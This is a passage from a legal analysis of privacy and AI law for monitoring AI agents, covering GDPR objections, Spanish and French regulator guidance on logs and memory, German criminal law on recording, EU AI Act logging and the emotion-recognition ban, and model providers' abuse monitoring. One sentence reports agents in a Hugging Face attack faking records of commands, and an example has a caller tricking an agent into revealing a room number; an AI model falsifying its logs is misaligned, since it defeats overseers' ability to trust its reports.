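The right to object avoids one of the problems with consent, because a dishonest caller can't use it to escape scrutiny. When a guest objects for reasons related to her own situation, the group must stop processing her data unless it has compelling grounds to continue or needs the data for a legal claim. It would rarely have compelling grounds to keep scoring an uneventful call about breakfast, but it could refuse to delete the record of a caller who had pretended to be a police officer to get a room number. The group therefore has to build in a way to honor objections.

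Article 22 restricts decisions made by software alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A low score for the agent has no such effect on the guest, but a monitor that labels callers as fraudsters and bars them from booking might have one. Having an employee click "approve" wouldn't necessarily avoid the rule. CIANum, citing a 2023 judgment on the German company SCHUFA's credit scores, emphasizes that the human review must be real and able to change the outcome.

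### Logs and memory in the Spanish and French guidance

The GDPR requires the hotel group to collect no more personal data than it needs and to keep it no longer than necessary, but sets no number of days. The 90-day limit on transcripts is therefore lawful only if the group can justify it, perhaps by showing that guests usually report booking errors within three months. Budapest Bank had a shorter limit of 45 days and was still found to have violated the GDPR.

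AI agents make these rules harder to follow because they leave records in many places. The AEPD describes logs as a safeguard that makes an agent's actions traceable and deters abuse. But it warns that logs can become "hyper-surveillance" if they store more about users than privacy and security require. It also warns that logs may be misused by staff or reused to train models.

The AEPD distinguishes a risk, which may never happen, from what it calls a critical impact, which is certain. Its example of the latter is recording all of a person's communications. On this view, the hotel group can't justify recording every call just by encrypting the files. Encryption makes a leak less likely, but the recording has already affected the guest. The group has to either show that this effect is proportionate to the purpose or record less.

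When several tasks share a language model, the model's logs can gather information about people from all of them. The AEPD's most useful suggestion is that a shared component record the source and type of each request but not its contents, which the controller keeps in a separate log for each task. In the hotel example, the hotel group would keep the only full transcript, and the transcription supplier and the model provider would store nothing the guest said.

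This conflicts less with safety than the warning about surveillance might suggest, because the AEPD also wants controllers to log the information an agent uses in its reasoning, the sources it consults and the outside services it calls. That is close to what Ezell and colleagues recommend for investigating incidents. However, investigators have no second copy to compare with the first. Some agents in the Hugging Face attack faked records of commands, and an independent log is one way to detect that. A deployer worried about tampering could keep a second copy for much less time than the first.

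The French note, dated July 20, 2026 by Digital Policy Alert's *France* (2026), focuses on memory. CIANum distinguishes an agent's context, which disappears when a task ends, from its memory, which carries information into later tasks. A hotel agent can finish a booking using only the context, but it needs memory to recall next year that the guest asked for a ground-floor room because of her knee.

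CIANum recommends giving each agent a separate memory that other agents can't read automatically. Each memory could be limited in size, and its entries could expire or be replaced by newer ones. For every task, the user should be able to see which data and outside services the agents used and in what order. CIANum also supports monitoring agents' actions in real time and raising an alert when they behave unusually, so it treats oversight as compatible with privacy.

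If the hotel group lets its agent search old monitoring transcripts to greet returning guests, it is using safety records for personalization, a new purpose that needs its own justification. In *Agentic AI*, an article from the CNIL's research lab, Darous (2026) warns that stored conversation histories and persistent memory make it easier to build detailed profiles of people.

Neither the Spanish nor the French document creates new law. CIANum wants the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, to write recommendations specific to AI agents. The Board and the European Commission are already working on guidelines on how the GDPR fits with the EU's AI Act.

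### Impact assessments and transfers to the United States

A controller must carry out an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The AEPD doesn't think using an AI agent always triggers this duty. In Germany, the hotel group should assume it does, because the regulators' list of cases that require an assessment includes customer support by AI. The assessment should describe the monitoring, explain why it is proportionate and say what the group will do about each risk. If a high risk remains, the group must consult the regulator before going ahead. The Budapest Bank case shows that an assessment can hurt a company that identifies a high risk but doesn't address it.

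If the hotel group's German subsidiary sends recordings to a US vendor, it must also meet the GDPR's rules on transfers outside the EU. The simplest way is to choose a vendor certified under the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, which the EU's General Court upheld in September 2025. Otherwise the subsidiary can use the European Commission's standard contract terms, after checking whether US law would undermine them. A guest who phones a US company directly isn't making a transfer under these rules, although the rest of the GDPR may still apply.

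Storing calls on European servers may not prevent an international data transfer, because giving the vendor's US staff remote access to the files also counts as one. If a controller can't find adequate safeguards, the AEPD advises it to redesign the agent or choose another.

### Voices and health details

Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to certain types of data, including health data and biometric data used to identify a person uniquely. A recording of a guest's voice counts as biometric data in this sense only if software measures the voice to work out or confirm who is speaking.

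A vendor's purpose therefore matters more than it does under the Illinois biometric law, where courts have focused on whether a company could identify someone. A vendor that measures voices only to separate the guest from the receptionist, and then deletes the measurements, has a good argument that Article 9 doesn't apply. To recognize returning guests by voice, it would normally need their explicit consent.

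Health details are more difficult because callers volunteer them. A guest may say she needs a wheelchair-accessible bathroom or a refrigerator for her insulin. The hotel group may have good reasons to know, but legitimate interests are not among the exceptions in Article 9. Telling a hotel agent about an illness doesn't make it public either. The group will therefore usually need explicit consent to record these details in the booking.

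The monitoring copy is the bigger problem, because the guest agreed to the use of their health details to arrange a suitable room, and that consent doesn't cover sharing them with a scoring vendor. In *Meta Platforms v. Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate the items, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under Article 9. On a strict reading, one remark about insulin could make it unlawful to score any of the transcript.

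The hotel group's best response is to remove such details before the vendor receives the text, and to keep the agent from asking about health unnecessarily. The AEPD suggests using small language models to detect sensitive data as it moves between an agent's components. No filter will catch everything, so some legal risk remains even for a careful deployer.

### Receptionists who take over a call

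When the agent transfers a guest to a receptionist, the monitoring may start to measure the receptionist's work. The GDPR protects her as fully as it protects the guest, and her consent is rarely a reliable legal basis because an employee can't easily refuse her employer. The hotel group would probably have to rely on legitimate interests again and weigh her interests separately from the guest's. Checking whether the agent gave the receptionist the right information is easier to justify than scoring her tone on every call.

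The AEPD warns that an agent's logs can build up a profile of the employees who work with it. It suggests recording only what traceability and security require, replacing names with codes, and setting expiry dates. In practice, the group could stop recording at the transfer, or continue but send only the agent's part to the scoring vendor. If managers want to use the scores in performance reviews, that is a new purpose, and they must tell staff about it.

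German employment law adds another obstacle. Many German workplaces have a works council, which employees elect to represent them. The council has a say in the introduction of technology that can monitor employees' behavior or performance, so if a German hotel has one, the hotel group can't start scoring calls there without involving the council. An agreement with the council can set useful limits, but it can't authorize anything the GDPR forbids.

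### Confidential calls and § 201 of the German criminal code

The EU's 2002 ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of communications. It requires member states to prohibit anyone other than the users from listening to, tapping or storing communications without the users' consent, unless the law authorizes it. Since December 2020 the rule has also covered internet calls and messaging services, so Europe has no equivalent of the gap that Guerra v. Papa John's opened in California law. A hotel that records its own calls can argue that it is one of the users, but a scoring vendor that listens live can't easily make that argument.

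An exception in the directive lets businesses record communications to provide evidence of a commercial transaction or other business communication, if national law authorizes it. Under the directive's preamble, a business should tell people about the recording beforehand and delete it no later than the end of the period for legally challenging the transaction.

A recording that proves which dates a guest booked fits this exception well. The hotel group could argue that a record of what its agent promised is evidence too. But scoring the call for unsafe behavior is a different purpose, and the exception does not address whether a vendor may analyze the recording.

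In Germany the more serious risk comes from § 201 of the criminal code. Anyone who records another person's privately spoken words without authorization faces up to three years in prison or a fine. Using such a recording or giving it to someone else is also a crime, so sending it to a scoring vendor could be a second offense. Like California's § 632, the section applies even to participants in the call. Prosecutors can normally act only if the person recorded files a complaint. They would charge the employees responsible, because German criminal law punishes only individuals.

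A careful balancing test under the GDPR is no defense to secret recording. The guest has to know about the recording and accept it. Someone who hears a clear announcement and keeps talking has probably accepted the recording under criminal law, though this is not consent under the GDPR. The safest approach is to ask for a "yes" before recording starts and to offer an unrecorded call to anyone who declines. The hotel group can then rely on consent for the recording and, if it makes this clear to the guest, on legitimate interests for checking the agent's answers.

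When a caller declines, the group could probably still oversee the agent by keeping the agent's half of the conversation and a log of what it did in the booking system, because § 201 protects another person's spoken words. It is less clear whether the group could transcribe the guest's half without saving the audio. The ban on recording concerns sound, but § 201 separately prohibits using a listening device to hear private words meant for someone else, and a prosecutor might apply that to a vendor that listens live.

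### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI systems, subject to the usual balancing test and an unconditional right to object. That would make the scoring vendor's training easier to defend, but a guest could stop the vendor from training on their data without giving a reason.

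The proposal would also create an exception in Article 9 for sensitive data that remain in an AI system despite reasonable efforts to keep them out. This exception could cover the remark about insulin that slips past a filter. As of December 2026, the EU does not appear to have adopted these amendments, so the hotel group should plan its monitoring around the existing text.

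## European duties to keep logs and limits on emotion analysis

In July 2026, the EU adopted changes to its AI Act that were also part of the Digital Omnibus package. The GDPR limits how much a deployer may keep about people, while the AI Act requires some companies to keep records of what their AI systems did. The AI Act also bans call monitoring that uses software to infer workers' emotions from their voices.

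### Which agents are high-risk

The AI Act's record-keeping duties apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its intended use appears in Annex III, which includes recruitment, credit scoring and sorting emergency calls.

The AI Act doesn't define "AI agent". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies agents by what they do and whose rights they affect, because most agents have a similar design. In its analysis, an agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, but a customer service agent is high-risk only if it feeds into credit or insurance decisions.

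The hotel group's agent is therefore not high-risk while it only takes bookings and answers questions. It would become high-risk if it also interviewed applicants for kitchen jobs or assessed whether guests were creditworthy enough to pay in installments. Splitting the work among several agents wouldn't avoid that classification, because the European Commission's draft guidelines call for assessing connected systems as a whole, according to Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high risk AI*.

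The monitoring software is more likely to be high-risk than the agent it monitors, because Annex III includes systems that evaluate workers' performance. A tool that scores only the agent's answers falls outside this category, but it would probably be included if it also scored receptionists after a transfer and managers used the results. Systems that don't materially influence decisions are exempt, but Gowling WLG describes this exception as narrow, and it never covers systems that profile people.

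### What the AI Act requires for high-risk systems

The AI Act divides its duties between the deployer and the "provider". The provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. For the hotel's phone agent, this is normally the agent vendor, not the company that developed the language model. The hotel group could become the provider if it had an agent built and ran it under the hotel's brand.

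Four requirements matter most for monitoring:

- **Logging.** Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people notice risks and check how the system is working.
- **Retention.** Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, especially data protection law, provide otherwise.
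- **Human oversight.** Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand it, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to give this job to people with the necessary training and authority.
- **Monitoring after release.** Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyze data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. Some of this data may come from deployers.

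Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system in Europe to learn how the system performs for its clients, whereas a vendor that learns from its clients' calls risks becoming an eavesdropper under California's § 631. The provider doesn't necessarily need the words of its clients' customers to do this, and Article 72 doesn't authorize it to build a different product.

### Dates after the July 2026 amendment

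The duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Ban on inferring workers' emotions from biometric data |
| August 2, 2026 | Duties to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system or that software is analyzing their emotions |
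| December 2, 2026 | Duty to make AI-generated audio, text and images detectable by software, for systems already on the market before August 2 |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as recruitment |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The amendment postponed only the part of the AI Act that contains the classification rules and Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26. Article 72 is in another part, so it formally applies already, but it has little effect because the rules that make a system high-risk don't apply yet. The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plans that Article 72 requires.

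Some systems will have even longer to comply. If a vendor launches a recruitment agent in November 2027, the high-risk duties won't apply to it until the vendor significantly changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes. The length of this grace period is hard to predict for an AI agent, because vendors often replace the underlying language model. Nannini and colleagues treat a related question, when an agent's changing behavior amounts to a "substantial modification", as one of the main difficulties in applying the AI Act to agents.

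### Telling callers that they are talking to an AI

Article 50 applies to the hotel's agent even if the agent isn't high-risk. Since August 2026, providers of AI systems that talk to people have had to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI. The only exception relevant to a hotel is when this is obvious to a reasonably observant person, which is hard to argue for a lifelike voice on the phone. The fine for a violation can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

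The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) add that an agent should disclose whom it is acting for. The guidelines aren't binding, but a hotel agent can easily follow them by introducing itself as the hotel's AI assistant. An agent that gave a human name and claimed to be an employee, as ConverseNow's agents allegedly did at Domino's, would be very hard to defend in Europe. A guest's own agent that phones the hotel and reaches a receptionist should likewise tell her that it is an AI and name the guest.

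Article 50 of the AI Act doesn't require the agent to mention monitoring. The European Commission lists systems that transcribe customer calls for behavioral analysis among those that don't interact directly with people. A greeting that mentions only the AI assistant can therefore satisfy the AI Act, but the GDPR requires the hotel group to disclose the recording and the scoring vendor as well.

### Can event records replace transcripts?

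The AI Act requires logs of "events" but doesn't mention transcripts. Article 12 specifies the minimum contents of a log for only one type of system, remote biometric identification, which recognizes people at a distance. Those logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the contents depend on what the log is for. European standards bodies are drafting more detailed rules, which they aimed to finish by the end of 2026, according to Nannini and colleagues.

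In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) offers a test for whether a log is detailed enough. A record is sufficient to answer a yes-or-no question about an event if some procedure can derive the correct answer from the record alone. No procedure can distinguish between two events that would leave identical records.

Suppose one caller asks the hotel's agent when breakfast starts, and another tricks it into revealing a guest's room number. In both cases the agent looks something up and replies. The table shows how two kinds of log might record the second call.

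| Time | Basic log | Log with labels and links |
|---|---|---|
| 21:04 | Agent read a database entry | Agent read a room number in reservation 4471; caller had not passed an identity check |
| 21:05 | Agent replied | Agent's reply contained the room number from reservation 4471 |

The breakfast call would leave the same basic log, so that log can't prove a leak. The second log can, without containing anything the caller said. Janssen argues that a record needs both labels that give events their legal meaning and links that show how one event led to another. In the second log, the label shows that the agent disclosed a room number, and the link shows where the number came from.

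This argument is nearly true by definition, and Janssen has not yet reported results from a planned experiment with three panels of experts, each using a different type of record. But the argument does show that a longer log isn't necessarily better, since ten thousand entries reading "agent replied" would reveal no more about the leak than one.

Event records can therefore probably satisfy Article 12, provided they have useful labels. But software has to read each reply to label it, so the agent's system still processes the conversation, if only for a moment. And if the software mislabels a reply, nobody can check the original words, as they could with a transcript. Janssen accepts that a record can pass this test and still be false.

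Article 14 is harder to satisfy with either kind of record. A log has to identify who had the authority to intervene and how much time they had, to show that a person could have done so. If a recruitment agent rejects applicants within seconds, even a perfect transcript would show only that nobody had time to stop it.

Monitoring under Article 72 may also require some transcripts. A provider that wants to know whether its recruitment agent treats applicants with foreign accents worse must compare many conversations, and a list of events may not show a difference in treatment. Janssen leaves such fairness questions outside the test. But the AI Act doesn't clearly require the provider to keep transcripts for every applicant, because it could study a sample of conversations or run test calls with actors.

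### Does the AI Act provide a GDPR legal ground?

The hotel group can't rely on a legal obligation to justify keeping its agent's conversations, because the agent isn't high-risk and the AI Act doesn't require logs from it. Postponing the high-risk duties doesn't affect the group.

The operator of a recruitment agent will have a duty to keep logs, but it can't rely on that duty until December 2, 2027. Earlier logging needs another legal ground, most likely legitimate interests. The operator could reasonably argue that it has to test its logging system before the deadline, but that would support a trial period better than several years of stored interviews.

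Once the logging duty applies, it should justify keeping the required logs for six months. It wouldn't automatically justify keeping full transcripts, because a company that can meet Article 12 with event records doesn't need transcripts to comply. The amended AI Act also states that EU privacy law applies to personal data processed under the Act and that, apart from two specific provisions, the Act doesn't affect the GDPR.

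A deployer can satisfy both laws by keeping event logs separate from transcripts. If the hotel group ran a high-risk agent and its transcripts were its only logs, deleting them after 90 days would breach the six-month rule. If it kept a separate event log for six months, it could still delete the transcripts after 90 days.

The July 2026 amendment added one of the two exceptions, Article 4a, which allows companies to use sensitive data such as health details to detect and correct bias, even in systems that aren't high-risk. The hotel group might use it to check whether its agent offers worse rooms to guests who mention a disability. But the group would have to show that synthetic or anonymized data wouldn't work, and it couldn't give other parties access to the sensitive data. The second condition seems to rule out sending the calls to a separate scoring vendor. Article 4a also doesn't cover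 general safety monitoring, so the group still needs another way to deal with the guest's remark about insulin.

### Calls that financial firms must record

Article 16(7) of MiFID II, the EU's main directive on investment services, requires firms to record phone calls and electronic messages that relate to client orders, including calls that were meant to lead to a trade but didn't. Firms must tell clients about the recording beforehand and give them a copy on request. They must also review the records periodically and keep them for five years, or up to seven if a regulator asks.

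If a broker's AI agent takes orders for shares by phone, the broker can rely on this legal obligation to record the calls and check them for compliance. A client can't stop the recording by invoking the GDPR's right to object, because that right doesn't apply to processing under a legal obligation. No EU law requires a hotel group to record its booking calls, even though bookings are transactions too.

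The broker's duty to record covers only calls about orders, so it wouldn't justify recording a client who phones to change her address. It also doesn't allow a vendor to train its own models on the recordings.

### The ban on inferring workers' emotions

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers companies that sell systems for this purpose and employers that use them. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, the ban protects workers at every stage from recruitment to dismissal, including in virtual workplaces. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a hotel group with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum is €70 million, compared with €40 million under the GDPR.

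Overseeing an AI agent probably doesn't count as a safety reason, because the Commission interprets "safety" here as protecting life and health, and measuring a receptionist's irritation does little to protect either.

The ban applies only to emotions inferred from biometric data, which the AI Act defines more broadly than the GDPR does. Voice measurements can qualify even if they can't identify the speaker. A vendor that deletes its voice measurements after each call has a good argument under Article 9 of the GDPR, but that argument wouldn't help it under the AI Act.

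Under the Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the ban, a call center may not use voice recognition to track its employees' emotions, such as anger. According to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, the ban doesn't cover software that tracks customers' emotions by voice, or software that infers anyone's emotions from written text alone. The text exception covers only what people write, so inferring emotions from the way an employee types is banned, according to Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025).

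The table applies these rules to the hotel group.

| Whose emotions | Inferred from the voice | Inferred from the words in a transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionist | Banned | Not banned, but high-risk from December 2027 if the group uses the scores to evaluate her |
| Guest | Not banned, but the group must tell her; high-risk from December 2027 | Not emotion recognition under the AI Act |
| AI agent | No restriction, because it has no emotions or biometric data to protect | No restriction |

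The GDPR still applies to every score about a receptionist or guest. Budapest Bank's software would not have breached the ban by ranking angry customers, but the bank had no valid legal ground for the analysis. The European Commission says that telling people about emotion recognition doesn't make it lawful. The duty to tell them also covers analysis done after the call, such as overnight scoring.

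The hotel group can safely score whether its agent sounded polite. It can also check a transcript for signs that a guest was unhappy with the agent's answer, if it can justify this under the GDPR. The ban doesn't cover guests, but that alone isn't a good enough reason to let a vendor measure their tone.

Measuring only guests' voices is difficult in practice. If the guest and the receptionist share one audio channel, diarization errors would cause a tool meant for guests to analyze some of the receptionist's speech. Separate channels would reduce this problem, and sending the vendor only text would avoid it. A model that processes the audio directly may use a speaker's tone even if the question is about her words.

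Under the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk systems, a company also can't avoid the rules by calling an angry emotion an "angry attitude", Hogan Lovells reports. Software that only detects a raised voice doesn't count as emotion recognition unless the hotel group uses the result to conclude that the receptionist was angry.

HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that the guidelines let call centers use these tools on employees' voices for their personal training, if the results aren't shared with human resources. Relying on this exception is risky because the guidelines aren't binding, and Article 5(1)(f) itself mentions only medical and safety reasons. The hotel group doesn't need the exception to oversee an AI agent.

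## Monitoring by the companies that provide the AI models

Even if the hotel group stops scoring its calls, the company that provides its AI model may still check what the hotel guests say. Model providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scan the conversations their models process for signs of misuse. They also scan conversations with their own public chatbots, where their legal position is stronger.

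### What the providers check and keep

OpenAI checks ChatGPT conversations in stages, according to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Software first looks for signs of harmful activity, using classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as threatening or harmless), language models, blocklists and tools that recognize known harmful files. Trained reviewers then examine what the software flags, the surrounding conversation and the user's past behavior, because software can miss what a person meant. Reviewers can dismiss the flag, ban the user or send the case for a longer investigation.

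OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) allows this monitoring to cover "any Content submitted or exchanged on our platforms". Content includes prompts, files and data from other services that a user connects to ChatGPT. When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI normally removes it from its systems within 30 days. It can keep material longer for safety or legal reasons, such as after banning an account, and it sets no maximum period.

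Different rules apply to the hotel group's calls, because the policy excludes content that OpenAI processes for customers of its business products. These customers often use an API, which lets their own software send requests to the model. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, the company by default keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to monitor for abuse, and these logs can include prompts and responses. It may keep them longer if the law requires it or if doing so is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm. A guest's request for a double room could therefore stay in OpenAI's logs for a month, even if the hotel group deleted its own transcript the same day.

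Business customers can apply for Zero Data Retention, which keeps their content out of these logs, with at least one exception. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to Zero Data Retention* that it will still keep images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which US law requires it to report.

A provider that stores nothing may not detect misuse spread over many harmless-looking requests. To address this, OpenAI planned to start introducing a system called Private Safety Processing in September 2026. Arkolith's *OpenAI Keeps Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models* explains that the system looks for patterns across related interactions and gives OpenAI only limited safety signals. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure or is encrypted with keys the customer controls.

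*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) quotes a September 2026 Anthropic policy that refers to systems flagging prompts and responses for harmful content. It also quotes a notice from the same month under which human reviewers, some from outside companies, read some of the data from Google's Gemini chatbot.

Both companies have kept some material much longer than 30 days. Anthropic's 2025 consumer rules allowed it to keep flagged conversations for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. Google kept chats that a reviewer had read for up to three years, even if the user deleted them. For businesses, Anthropic offered contracts under which it stored no prompts or responses but still kept the classifiers' results.

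### Can a company intercept a message sent to it?

A person who types a question into ChatGPT is sending it to OpenAI, since the model can't be a party to the conversation. The party rule of the federal Wiretap Act and the similar rule under California's § 631 therefore cover OpenAI. On this argument, it makes no difference whether OpenAI reads a message with the model that answers it or with a second model used to look for threats.

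Section 632 applies to participants, but a claim under it would have to overcome the presumption that written chats aren't confidential. ChatGPT users can also see that the service saves their conversations.

The argument is weaker when people outside the company read the conversations. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action in September 2026. They allege that people at third-party companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, and that OpenAI misled users about their privacy. OpenAI can point out that its privacy policy mentions vendors that provide "support and safety services" on its instructions. It would also be difficult to claim that the contractors intercepted anything in transit if they read only saved chats.

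A guest who phones the hotel group has a much better case against the model provider than a ChatGPT user has against OpenAI, since the guest believes she is talking to the hotel. Judge Illston refused to treat ConverseNow as a party to calls that its own agent answered, because callers thought they had reached Domino's. A model provider is even further removed from the call, and the guest may not even know which company supplied the agent.

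The provider would then have to argue that it is the hotel's tool. Under the extension test, a company that only generates the agent's replies probably counts as one. Abuse monitoring weakens that argument because the provider does it partly to protect its own services, and a guest could argue that this is a separate purpose from the hotel's. The provider could answer that nobody can responsibly sell access to a powerful model without watching for misuse, so monitoring is part of the service the hotel bought. A judge who accepts this might still rule against the provider under the capability test if the provider could use the calls in other ways.

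Zero Data Retention would help a provider under the capability test, since it can't train on words it hasn't kept. It wouldn't fully protect the provider under § 631, which concerns reading a message rather than storing it. A classifier that checks the guest's words before the model answers may be reading them in transit, even if the provider deletes them immediately afterward.

### Messages from people who agreed to nothing

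When a user asks an agent to summarize her inbox, the model provider receives messages from people who may never have heard of it. The user can accept the provider's terms for herself, but not for those people.

A user's consent is normally enough under the Wiretap Act, but California also requires the senders' consent if someone reads the messages in transit. An agent that opens an e-mail the day after it arrived is probably not intercepting it. An agent that listens to a live meeting is in much the same legal position as Otter's assistant.

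Scanning e-mail before delivery falls between these cases. In 2013 Judge Lucy Koh let people who had never used Gmail, but had written to people who did, proceed with claims against Google. They alleged that Google scanned their messages for advertising before delivering them. Koh refused to infer that they had consented just by sending an e-mail. The same argument could apply to an agent that screens incoming mail for its user, although a plaintiff would have to show what the agent read, as the dismissal of Thele v. Google illustrates.

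OpenAI also lets users of some services message one another, and it treats those messages as content that it may monitor. It can't easily claim to be the intended recipient of a message between users, so its defense would have to rest on both users' consent or, under federal law, on the exception for communication providers that RingCentral used successfully.

### The suits over ChatGPT and Grok

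Class actions over ChatGPT and xAI's chatbot Grok use wiretap law against model providers, but they concern outside tracking software rather than safety monitoring.

Amargo Couture, a San Diego resident, sued OpenAI on May 13, 2026, on behalf of everyone in the United States who has used ChatGPT's website. She alleges that the site sent users' questions and identifying details to Meta and Google in real time, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT sued over secret data transfers to Meta and Google*. Her *Class Action Complaint* (2026) relies on the Wiretap Act, §§ 631 and 632 of CIPA, and California's constitutional and common-law privacy rights. p4sc4l's *When a user communicated with ChatGPT* notes that a similar earlier suit, Lim v. OpenAI, ended in a voluntary dismissal the same day Couture sued.

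OpenAI asked Judge Marilyn Huff to dismiss Couture's suit, and Couture amended the complaint before Huff ruled. MLex's *Amended US claims filed against OpenAI over alleged wiretapping* (2026) quotes the new version, which accuses OpenAI of building both companies' technology into its website's code. Couture also cites a January report in which OpenAI called ChatGPT a "healthcare ally" that 40 million people consult each day, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a judge to toss an amended ChatGPT privacy suit* (2026). The report could help her show that users share private information with ChatGPT.

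On August 19 OpenAI moved to dismiss the amended claims. It argues that Couture agreed to the data practices of ChatGPT, Facebook and Google by using all three, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves to dismiss amended US claims over alleged wiretapping* (2026). OpenAI also claims that its policies "expressly inform users" that it may disclose prompts to third parties, as quoted in MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). As of December 2026, Huff does not appear to have ruled.

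Top Class Actions (2026) reports that Austin Skaggs sued xAI in federal court in California one day after Couture filed her suit. Like Couture, he relies on the Wiretap Act and CIPA. He alleges that companies including Google, Meta and TikTok received users' conversations with Grok.

In August 2026 a federal judge refused to send what appears to be the same suit to Texas. xAI had relied on a clause in its terms requiring users to sue there. The judge found that Grok's sign-up and chat screens didn't give reasonably conspicuous notice of those terms, as Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* reports. No court appears to have ruled on the wiretap claims since.

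That procedural ruling could matter more for safety monitoring than the tracking claims do. If users never had fair notice of a company's terms, the company will struggle to show that they consented to anything in them, including monitoring. The company could still argue that it was the intended recipient, since that argument doesn't depend on the terms.

### The Stored Communications Act

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 covers messages that a service has stored. Section 2701 prohibits breaking into a communication service to obtain them, but exempts access that the provider authorizes. A provider can therefore search its own servers for misuse, and let its reviewers do so, without violating that section.

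Disclosing what it finds is harder. Under § 2702, a covered service that is open to the public may not knowingly give the contents of customers' messages to anyone else unless an exception applies. Four exceptions matter most here:

- The sender, the recipient or, for some services, the customer consents.
- The provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure to the government without delay.
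- The disclosure is necessary to provide the service or to protect the provider's own rights or property.
- The provider came across the contents inadvertently, they appear to concern a crime, and it gives them to the police.

The emergency exception doesn't cover warnings to other companies. In its privacy policy, OpenAI reserves the right to share users' data with "industry peers", which could help them stop a hacker who moves from one model to another. If the Act applies, OpenAI could share what a user wrote only with the user's consent or to protect its own property. Describing the hacker's methods without quoting their messages would carry less risk.

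Cheon and colleagues leave open whether the Act applies to chatbots at all. The Act covers two kinds of service. The first is an electronic communication service, which has the same meaning as in the Wiretap Act. That definition fits messages between ChatGPT users but fits conversations with the model poorly, because a company doesn't become a communication service just by corresponding with its customers. In Crowley v. CyberSource (2001), a federal judge rejected the theory that receiving information electronically from customers made Amazon such a service.

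The other kind, a remote computing service, stores or processes data for the public, and ChatGPT does both. But § 2702 protects this data only if the provider holds it solely to store or process it for the customer, and isn't authorized to access the contents to provide other services. OpenAI may train its models on consumers' chats unless they opt out, so a court could decide that the protection doesn't apply. A California appeals court took a similar view of Snap and Meta in 2024, and the California Supreme Court then agreed to review the case.

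Oddly, this reading gives a company more freedom to disclose its customers' words the more it uses them. Business customers whose contracts forbid training have a stronger claim to protection. The hotel group itself is probably outside the Act when it stores its own calls, because it sells rooms rather than storage or communication services. The Act therefore wouldn't stop it from giving the police a recording of a caller who threatened a receptionist.

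### When providers report users to the police

In June 2025 OpenAI suspended an account over conversations about gun violence but didn't tell the police. In February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. In September 2026 police in Florida arrested a woman who had written to Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic had detected the messages and contacted the authorities.

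Cheon and colleagues use these cases to introduce their October 2026 study of "proactive referral", their term for a company reporting a private conversation without a government request. Drawing on US rules about when therapists, health care providers and communication services may break confidentiality, they developed eight criteria for judging when this is justified. They call a criterion "presumptive" if a company may depart from it only under a narrow exception that it has published in advance.

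Three of the researchers then read 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, and independently judged what each company disclosed. In the final round, all three agreed on 41 of 48 judgments, and the majority decided the rest.

| Criterion | Status | What the six companies' documents disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Serious danger to life or physical safety | Required | Only OpenAI limits referrals to this |
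| Harm is imminent | Presumptive | Only OpenAI limits referrals to this |
| Target is identifiable | Presumptive | No company requires it |
| A person decides, based on facts, and the company publishes the deciding factors | Required | Only OpenAI says that people review cases first; no company publishes the factors |
| Police receive only cases of danger to others, not self-harm | Recommended | Only OpenAI says so |
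| Company sends only the necessary information | Required | Only Microsoft says it limits the amount |
| State separately controls use of the conversation to punish the user | Recommended | Not assessed, since this is up to the state |
| Notice of the procedure beforehand, and of the referral afterward | Required beforehand, recommended afterward | Only OpenAI explains both its procedure and its criteria; no company promises notice afterward |

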